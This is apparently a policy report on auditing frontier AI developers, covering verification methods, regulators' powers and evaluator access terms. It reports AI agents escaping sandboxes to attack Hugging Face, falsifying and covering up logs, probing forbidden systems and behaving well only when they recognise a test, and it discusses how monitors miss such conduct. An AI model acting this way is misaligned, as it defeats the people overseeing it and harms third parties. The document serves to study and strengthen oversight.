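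| Repeating parts of training | That the stated data and code produced a checkpoint | Storage, and a share of the training compute | Research on small models |
| Proving which model gave a reply | That a particular set of weights produced it | At least 70 times the usual GPU time | Prototype |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared work explains the chips' use | Reliable chip counts and usage records | Usable for large discrepancies |
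| Secure analysis | A result calculated from data that stay with the developer | Preparing the system; approving code and outputs | Usable on site; remote versions less tested |

To re-run an evaluation, auditors need the same checkpoint, test, tools and number of attempts. The developer must also keep the model in working order, which OpenAI had not done with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Even then, auditors should expect some random variation. Suppose a developer reports that a model deceived users in 5% of 200 scenarios, and auditors get 9% in 200 new ones. A gap at least that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten even if nothing had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the developer and the auditors would each need to test about 630 scenarios.

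Auditors could examine training environments to find out why a model behaves as it does. If 1% of a developer's 50,000 environments rewarded agents for probing forbidden systems, as some of OpenAI's did, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At two hours per environment, one specialist would need about 15 weeks to examine the sample. The specialist might still miss the fault, because an environment can look harmless until a model finds a way to cheat in it.

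Training may use some environments thousands of times and others only once, so a sample of the model's practice attempts would better show what it learned than a sample from the list of environments. Auditors should keep the transcripts of these attempts with their scores, since they show what behaviour the grader rewarded.

### Fixing the record in advance

A developer that knows what auditors are looking for could alter its files before an audit. It can make such changes detectable with a cryptographic commitment. A program called a hash function turns each file into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can in practice produce a different file with the same fingerprint.

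The developer would send the supervisor a fingerprint of each checkpoint and each batch of training data soon after creating it. The fingerprints would reveal almost nothing about the contents. If auditors later asked for the March checkpoint, they could calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one the developer had sent. A match would show that the file was the same, but not that the developer had sent fingerprints for all its checkpoints or had used the listed data.

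A log can use the same idea, with each new fingerprint calculated from the latest record and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint *n* = hash(fingerprint *n* − 1, record *n*)

If someone edits record 500, every fingerprint from the 500th onward changes and no longer matches the copies the supervisor already has. The developer should send the newest fingerprint every few minutes, because an agent could still rewrite any records added since the last one was sent without being detected. The fingerprints are tiny, so sending them this often would take little bandwidth.

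Such a log would have preserved the records that OpenAI's agents falsified from the start, so the developer also has to record commands with software that agents cannot control. In an October 2026 post, METR said that AI systems had started covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools they use to observe these systems as security-critical infrastructure.

Commitments also make it possible to check how a developer trained a model. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that developers save enough information about each training run for inspectors to verify it later. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud described a way to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer provides its training data, code and a series of checkpoints. Auditors choose some of the intervals between checkpoints,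 repeat the training for each one and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint.

If a developer has lied about the data in 100 of a training run's 1,000 intervals, auditors who repeat 30 intervals at random have about a 96% chance of choosing at least one false one. This takes 3% of the compute used in the original training. If the developer lied about only one interval, the chance falls to 3%, and one interval might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

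Choi and colleagues therefore added checks that need less computation and can cover more of the run. One uses the fact that models briefly predict recent training data better than other data. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on a batch that the developer claims to have just used, the claim is probably false. Another requires the developer to fix the random numbers used in training beforehand, so that it cannot choose them later to support a false account. Their methods caught a wide range of attempts to cheat in experiments, but the language models tested were much smaller than today's.

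Reinforcement learning would be harder to check this way because the model produces its own practice attempts during training, so the developer cannot commit to them in advance. The developer could instead commit to the environments before training starts and to the transcripts as the model produces them. Auditors would also need to allow for small rounding differences between chips, which can grow over a long run, but a generous allowance might let a dishonest developer hide a change.

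### Proving which model gave an answer

An auditor who tests a model through an API normally has to trust the developer to provide the right model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for checking this. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights and can then attach a cryptographic proof to a reply. Anyone with the fingerprint can verify that those weights produced the reply, without seeing them.

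Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a test of FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 chip, a type common in AI data centres, processed about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Preparing the model took 39 minutes, after which the system could prove about 16 million requests.

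The test used 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. Proving every reply would therefore take far too much chip time for most purposes, but a developer could save all its replies, commit to them, and let auditors choose which to check. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7–9% to the chip time. If someone had replaced the model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one replacement.

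The prototype is also much faster than some earlier systems. One of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figure reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

The method cannot yet handle the work of a typical coding agent because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens of text. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions. It works only with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use part of their network for each token. It also requires a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched this version's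 choices throughout. A developer would therefore have to run this version, or auditors would have to accept a looser check.

A valid proof would show which model gave a reply, but not how the developer trained the model or whether it is safe. It also would not show that the developer used the same model for its internal agents, unless auditors checked the agents' replies too.

### Counting chips and analysing data in place

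Compute accounting can reveal training runs that a developer has not declared. METR used a limited form of it at Anthropic, using data on training compute to rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. An inspector looking for a secret training run would need more independent evidence.

Shavit proposed changing the built-in software of AI chips so that they occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. Inspectors could visit a data centre, examine a random sample of chips, and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a declared training run. If a secret run used 10% of the chips, a sample of 50 would have more than a 99% chance of including at least one chip from that run. Because inspectors would need to know where the chips were, Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory so that nobody could assemble a large hidden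 stock.

Auditors can also analyse data without taking copies away. In the simplest arrangement, they work on the developer's premises and leave with only approved results. A developer could also let them send a program to the data, such as one that counts how often agents tried to leave their sandboxes and returns only the total. Some chips can isolate the program and confirm which code ran. This would let auditors run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material.

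Auditors would have to know what to ask, though, and surprising facts often turn up only when someone reads the original records. A narrow query could also reveal sensitive information, such as an unreleased model's score, so the developer would want to approve what leaves the system. If the developer can reject results after seeing them, the auditors should record the rejections. Charnock and colleagues cite recent proposals from OpenMined and Transluce that begin to set technical priorities for embedded assessments or to test methods for them.

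### When a model recognises the test

A perfectly authentic test result can still be misleading if the model recognised that it was under test. Suppose a model misbehaves in some share of ordinary tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it never mistakes ordinary work for a test, then

rate in ordinary work = rate observed in tests / (1 − share of tests recognised)

If auditors observe misbehaviour in 1% of tests, and the model always behaves well in tests it recognises, the true rate is 1.25% if it recognises 20% of the tests and 10% if it recognises 90%. Auditors can measure the observed rate but can only estimate the share of tests that the model recognised.

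The best clue that a model recognises a test is often what it writes. During training, for example, o3 remarked increasingly often that it might be under test. But such remarks don't directly measure recognition. A model can mention a test without changing its behaviour, or recognise one without writing about it. In its 2025 review, METR warned that Opus 4 might be able to do simple reasoning about being evaluated without making it visible.

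METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 was about the same concern. METR thought the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate test recognition and hidden reasoning more deeply.

The model might recognise an independent evaluator's questions as easily as the company's, even if the evaluator writes better ones. Cryptography does not help, because auditors who repeat the company's test on the right checkpoint will probably get the same misleading score.

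Auditors with internal access can make their tests harder to recognise. They can copy real tasks from the company's records, with the same tools, messy files and unclear instructions, and change only the detail they want to study. They can also compare test results with a random sample of transcripts from ordinary internal use. If agents ignore their permissions in 0.1% of tests but 1% of comparable real tasks, the tests underestimate how often this happens in real use.

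The comparison works best for fairly common misbehaviour. If a model attempts serious sabotage once in a million tasks, a sample of 3,000 ordinary transcripts would almost certainly contain no example. Auditors would have to create situations that make sabotage more likely, and those are often the situations a model can most easily identify as tests.

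## Which body does which part of the work

Overseeing an AI developer involves setting standards, receiving and analysing its reports, auditing it on site, judging what the results mean, ordering changes and informing the public. The NRC does nearly all of this for American nuclear plants, so it can order changes based on a resident inspector's finding without involving another agency. In AI, emergency management offices, attorneys general, private auditors and the developers themselves each do part of the work, and some of it goes undone.

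### Who does each job in December 2026

The table below includes duties that start in 2027 or 2028. Two of the bodies in it, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rely on voluntary agreements with developers to test models.

| Job | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | European Union | United Kingdom | US federal government |
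|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Developer, in its own safety framework | Developer, in its own framework | Developer, in its own framework | AI Act and code of practice | Nobody | Companies that signed the White House Accord (voluntary) |
| Receive reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency; also attorney general for incidents | AI Office | AISI (voluntary) | CAISI (voluntary) |
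| Analyse reports | The same office, without the full assessments | DIGIT | Emergency management agency | AI Office, advised by a scientific panel | AISI | CAISI |
| Audit on site | Nobody | Nobody | Private auditor, from 2028 | Nobody, though the AI Office can test models | Nobody | Private auditor (voluntary) |
| Judge the results | Attorney general and courts, on compliance | Attorney general and courts, on compliance | Auditor, attorney general and courts, on compliance | AI Office, on compliance and risk | Nobody | Company's board (voluntary) |
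| Order changes | Nobody; fines only | Nobody; fines only | Nobody; fines only | European Commission | Nobody | No general power in law |
| Inform the public | Developer; state publishes yearly totals | Developer; DIGIT | Developer, including audit results | Developer | AISI, for some tests | CAISI, for some tests |

The three state laws look alike because they share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Britain, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argued that a clear bill would give developers predictable rules, but a government update on AI in September 2026 listed no such bill.

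No law in the table sends public officials to inspect a developer on site. Outside the EU, no official has a clear legal duty to decide whether a model is too dangerous to use. The EU's powers apply to models on its market, so it is doubtful that any regulator could stop a company from training a model it never releases, or from using it internally. Most of the agents in the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model.

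The jobs are also poorly connected. If California's Office of Emergency Services reads a worrying summary, it cannot send an auditor to find out more, whereas a bank supervisor could.

### What the European AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers in the table, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand the documents a company must keep about a model, and any other information needed to check compliance. In each request, it has to state the purpose, list what the company must supply and set a deadline.

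If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests and request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

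The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with €20 billion in revenue is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI* gives $3 million for Illinois. A single state fine would not deter a developer that could save $5 million by switching off its monitors.

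Under Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that decline to sign the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Giving these companies more attention is a sensible way for the Office to use its small staff.

Article 92 still covers testing a model and does not mention visiting a company's offices or interviewing its engineers. An evaluation of the model alone could have missed every fault that METR's researcher found in Anthropic's monitoring. The AI Office could ask about monitoring under Article 91, but the company would be giving its own account.

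The EU also relies on private evaluators. Signatories of the code agree to have qualified outsiders test each new model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release.

### Compliance audits and assessments of risk

Illinois is the first US state to require audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July. Large developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

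A compliance audit establishes whether a company did what the law or its own framework requires. A risk assessment estimates how much harm the company's models could do, given how it trains, uses and guards them. A company can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model's hacking skills before release and to monitor the agents that write its internal code. The auditor confirms that the company does both. The company also runs thousands of unmonitored agents in hacking tests, but the framework promises nothing about those agents. The company would pass the audit with much the same weakness that OpenAI had in July. A risk assessor would start by asking which agents could do the most damage, and would probably examine the hacking tests on the first day.

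Compliance audits still have advantages. Two competent auditors should usually agree on whether a company kept a specific promise, and a court can enforce the result. Agreeing on whether a risk is acceptable is much harder. But when companies write their own standards and can be fined for breaking them, they have a reason to promise less, for example by committing only to "appropriate monitoring", which is almost impossible to violate.

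Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said in a discussion on 1 December that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested building on the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Agreeing on a standard could take years, and one written for today's models may be out of date by then.

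California has begun to organise the supply of auditors. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. A State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined an audit as either a check against state law or an assessment under an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could be close to a risk assessment, depending on who writes the standard and how demanding it is. These laws cover who may audit and how, while the requirement to be audited comes from Illinois law.

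### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to four layers:

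1. controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment;
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
3. an independent auditor or evaluator from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so this is closer to a compliance audit than to an assessment of risk. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four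 commitments requires the company to share the report with the government.

The accord may become more than this. On 4 October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) quotes its chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, as saying after the first meeting that it had agreed on a "protocol and path" for making sure that companies implement the accord. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the task force is also considering mandatory incident reports.

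Federal officials sometimes act without a clear procedure. During tests, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Clayton said the government immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a recurrence. ARI writes that the administration regularly blocks frontier model releases based on criteria it has not specified. Informal pressure can be quick, but developers cannot prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

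Congress could replace this with law, though probably not soon. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding new obligations on third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, published an outline of a new version on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can still veto bills. Two of the three speakers on the 1 December panel doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

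### Five ways to divide the work

**A public supervisor.** Under Wills's proposal, one government agency would do most of the jobs itself. Its powers would include undoing a deployment, as Bennett notes in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. With these jobs in one agency, the people who find a problem would work with those who can act on it.

Its success would depend on hiring. Wills thinks some talented people would accept a lower salary in return for real authority over important decisions. That is plausible for some, and the supervisor would not need a huge staff. Overseeing five developers would take 75 to 100 people if each company were assigned as many as the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banks in 2014. But a government that could not hire these people would have little idea how to use its extensive powers.

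**A federal regulator with private help.** ARI's plan also starts with the government doing all the work. It would cover only companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would set minimum standards, which would remove the incentive for companies to write weak frameworks. Examiners would check whether each company's framework meets those standards and whether the company follows it.

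Accredited private firms could later take over part of the first task but never the second. In an intermediate phase, the government and one firm chosen by the developer would each examine every area of risk. In the last phase, two firms would do so, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The government would still do some of the examinations in every area so that its staff kept the ability to check the firms' work.

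Using two examiners costs more, but it gives the regulator a way to estimate what both have missed. If the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and six are the same, then

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two have found 16 different faults between them, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that they work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both tend to find the obvious ones, more than four will remain.

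**Private auditors under public oversight.** Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would set up this arrangement, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to be that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

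Private groups such as METR already have experience that few governments can match, so this arrangement could start sooner than a new agency. But its auditors could only report what they found. *Who Can Say No?* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about delegated checking. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Independent auditors would have weaker ties to the company they check than Boeing's own staff had, but a government that relied on them entirely could still lose the ability to notice their mistakes.

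In 2024, Merlin Stein and co-authors compared auditing in other high-risk industries and suggested dividing audits between public bodies and private firms by how sensitive the work is. Public staff would carry out the tests that need deep access to a model or involve the most dangerous information. Private firms would audit governance and security, which they already do in other industries, and run tests that need only ordinary access. Stein and co-authors thought a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees.

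The division makes sense for protecting secrets, but it would work less well for finding faults, which often span several categories. The case of Anthropic's unmonitored subagents, for example, involved a monitoring gap, a setting that anyone could change, and a model's behaviour, so the private and public teams would need to read each other's notes.

**Supervision by contract.** *Who Can Say No?* proposes that companies sign a contract giving an independent team an employee's access and the authority to stop certain actions. The team could block training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated capability level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. The paper argues that Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators provides the access but not the power to stop anything. New York's banks accepted a similar arrangement before the United States had a central bank.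 Their clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination.

The contract's great attraction is that no legislature has to act first, but that is also why a company could leave. A developer facing the loss of a year's work might withdraw, restructure, or move the project somewhere the contract does not apply. The first company to sign would also accept limits that its rivals did not face, so the paper suggests that the power to stop training and releases should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed. The paper treats the contract as preparation for a law.

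| Arrangement | Powers | Expertise | Speed | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | Can demand information and delay or undo a deployment | Must compete with industry for staff | Slow to set up, fast once running | Broad, but creates a valuable target for hackers |
| Federal regulator with private help | Binding standards, fines and emergency orders | Government at first, private firms later | Needs a law; emergency orders take effect at once | Confidential filings; more people see them in later phases |
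| Private auditors under public oversight | Auditors report; government has to go to court | Strong from the start | Quick to set up, slow to stop anything | Depends on what the law makes companies share |
| Mix divided by sensitivity | Depends on the public body | Draws on both | Passing work between teams takes time | Public staff handle the most sensitive material |
| Contract | Can stop listed actions while the company remains a party | Draws on the same few specialists | Quickest to start; team on site can act immediately | Like an employee's, unless the contract has many exceptions |

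ARI's division looks the most convincing of the five. It lets private experts handle questions with fairly definite answers and leaves decisions about acceptable risk to people accountable to the public. But it depends on Congress, and on the government hiring capable examiners before any private market exists. Until then, developers that already admit outside evaluators could add a clause letting those evaluators stop the most dangerous activities.

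### What internal audit and the board can add

Large banks usually separate three kinds of staff. Business units manage the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff set limits and monitor whether the units stay within them. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to a committee of the board, so a manager they criticise cannot easily silence them. In an AI company, researchers would be responsible for the agents they run, safety and security staff would operate the monitors, and internal auditors would test whether the monitors work and whether anyone reads what they flag.

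Internal auditors work at the company all year and already have permission to see its secrets. They could check a sample of agent sessions every month, or set off a test alert on a Sunday night, at little extra cost. They could also verify the company's figures before it sends them to its supervisor.

Outside auditors can then save time by testing the internal team's work. Suppose the internal team checks 3,000 sessions a month, and the auditors repeat 150 randomly chosen checks. If they find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the internal team got fewer than 2% of its checks wrong. If they find several, they should stop relying on the team and do more of the work themselves.

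Internal auditors are employees and may share the company's assumptions about what matters. If the board wants to hide something, the auditors can do little except report it to a regulator. They should also not help fix the problems they find. The White House Accord makes its internal team responsible for ensuring both that controls work and that the company fixes any problems. If the same people design a fix and later audit it, they will be judging their own work.

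The board can do things no auditor can, such as cancel a project, move money to security or replace the chief executive. But directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An audit committee could meet the auditors without executives present, hire its own technical adviser, and ask at each meeting for a list of findings that are past their deadline. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, so such a list would have given its directors reason to challenge the executives.

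Some safeguards protect the people who raise concerns. Kodama and Chen report that signatories of the EU's code agree to keep risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. SB 53 requires large developers to give monthly updates on the investigation to any employee in California who reports a danger internally and anonymously. *Who Can Say No?* proposes adding a written record, made before each major decision, of who objected and whether anyone answered. The supervisor could read the objectors' names, but the public could not.

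### Getting a serious finding to someone who can act

A warning is less likely to reach the supervisor the more people it has to pass through. If five people in turn have to decide whether to pass it on, and each does so 90% of the time, it has only a 59% chance of arriving. With a second, independent route of the same length, the chance that it arrives by at least one route rises to 83%. An auditor should therefore be able to contact the supervisor directly as well as report through the company.

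*Who Can Say No?* proposes that a concern should go first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step. This suits most findings, because the people closest to a problem can usually fix it fastest, but it would be too slow for the most serious ones. If the two steps inside the company took a week each, the independent body would hear after two weeks, whereas OpenAI's agents got from the internet to Hugging Face's systems in three days.

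The route should therefore depend on the danger. The deadlines below are only an illustration:

| Finding | Who hears, and when | Who can order action |
|---|---|---|
| A few low-risk agents are missing from a log | Team manager within a week; supervisor in the audit report | Manager |
| Monitors miss agents that can change training code | Senior executive and supervisor within 24 hours; board within a week | Executive, or supervisor if the company misses its deadline |
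| Agents have left their sandbox and are attacking another company | Security staff, executives, board chair, supervisor and the victim, all at once | Any on-call employee can pause the work; supervisor must agree to a restart |

In the United States, the last column would be partly empty, because no supervisor has the authority it describes. The federal proposals differ most on this point. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found on 8 July that agents had reached the internet could have waited until 11 July, the day of the breach, to tell the Department of Commerce. The department would then have had to convince a judge, and the danger might not have met the draft's threshold.

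ARI would let a few senior officials issue an order that takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or about to happen. This seems a better balance for a fast-moving technology, since a mistaken order might halt a company's work for three days. But an official could still misuse such an order to punish a company, so the government should have to publish its reasons afterwards.

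Findings also need to reach other developers. After inspectors found cracked tubes at the Oconee nuclear plant, the NRC could ask similar plants to look for the same fault. An auditor who discovered that one AI company's monitors did not cover subagents would normally owe that company confidentiality and could not warn its competitors. A public body that received findings from every auditor could ask every developer whether it had the same gap, without naming the company where it was found. It could also change the standards and required reports to address the gap.

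A supervisor may also receive a warning and decide to do nothing. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* recommends that supervisors record their decisions not to act, and that someone else review them. The review should happen while there is still time to change the decisions.

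## Access terms, publication rights and the independence of auditors

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. No US law sets what such evaluators may see or publish, so each company negotiated its own terms. Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies how they work internally.

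### Two sets of terms

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes how Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers. Lowest-tier evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Top-tier evaluators, so far only METR, also get roughly the same access as an employee. SecureBio, at the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it wider access and publication rights, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA.

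OpenAI agreed on a separate assignment with each group. Transluce sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and thezvi quotes Apollo's.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo: whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it. METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: what happens inside models during training |
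| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Staff | Six | Apollo: six |
| Systems open | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records, depending on the assessor |
| Systems closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything else OpenAI declines to share |
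| Contact with employees | Staff can talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the closed categories | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of Transluce's team |
| Who pays | Anthropic provides computers and offices, and says evaluators should be financially independent | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides its computing power, devices and workspace |
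| Control over publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo and Transluce can say how they affected the conclusions |

METR can see whatever Anthropic's risk teams can, except material in excluded categories. OpenAI's assessors see what the company has approved. One of them, Transluce, can request more during its six-week assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. An auditor in that position may never learn about a system that nobody mentions. Transluce will at least report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

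The categories of information that Anthropic keeps closed could also matter. Monitoring software often relies on the reasoning that models write down, but a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR would have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that someone switched off a monitor for a week in May. If Apollo has the logs, it can check the claim and publish it. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule fairly protects OpenAI from rumours, but it is hardest to satisfy for facts that nobody recorded, which are largely what auditors interview staff to learn.

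The ban on publishing results about internal models seriously limits Transluce's work. Most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were copies of such a model, and if Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, it could not mention the problem in its public report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions that Transluce cannot settle with OpenAI's staff.

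That committee has some record of using its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, cites trial testimony that the committee formally asked for delays to two models and that its requests for information delayed others. The group still doubts that the nonprofit's oversight of the company is independent enough, partly because of the events surrounding the Hugging Face attack.

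### Who controls what evaluators publish

OpenAI had more control over publication earlier in the year. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results (METR, 2026). METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's agent monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

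In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. But an evaluator may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations.

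OpenAI now also lets Apollo and Transluce describe the effect of redactions. Apollo adds that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

A veto can mislead readers even if a company rarely uses it. If a share *u* of all reviews are unfavourable and the company blocks a share *b* of those, then

unfavourable share of published reviews = *u*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ub*)

If 30% of reviews are unfavourable and the company blocks half of those, only about 18% of the published reviews will be unfavourable. Readers who know about the veto but not how often the company uses it cannot correct for this, so favourable reviews also lose some of their value. SecureBio's reviews of Anthropic still have this weakness.

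A right to redact does less harm than a veto if it covers only narrow categories of information. But Anthropic's right to redact METR's November study was much broader, so readers need to know the terms of each report as well as the evaluator's tier. METR had begun to help with this by March, when it judged Anthropic's redactions in the Opus 4.6 risk report against four criteria and tried to mark each place where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

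Companies can also delay publication. In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a fault that an attacker could exploit. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix them, then publish whether or not the repair is finished. Without a fixed deadline, a company could keep a finding private until it had replaced the affected model.

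### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-like access on 12 September, but Transluce's announcement describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply.

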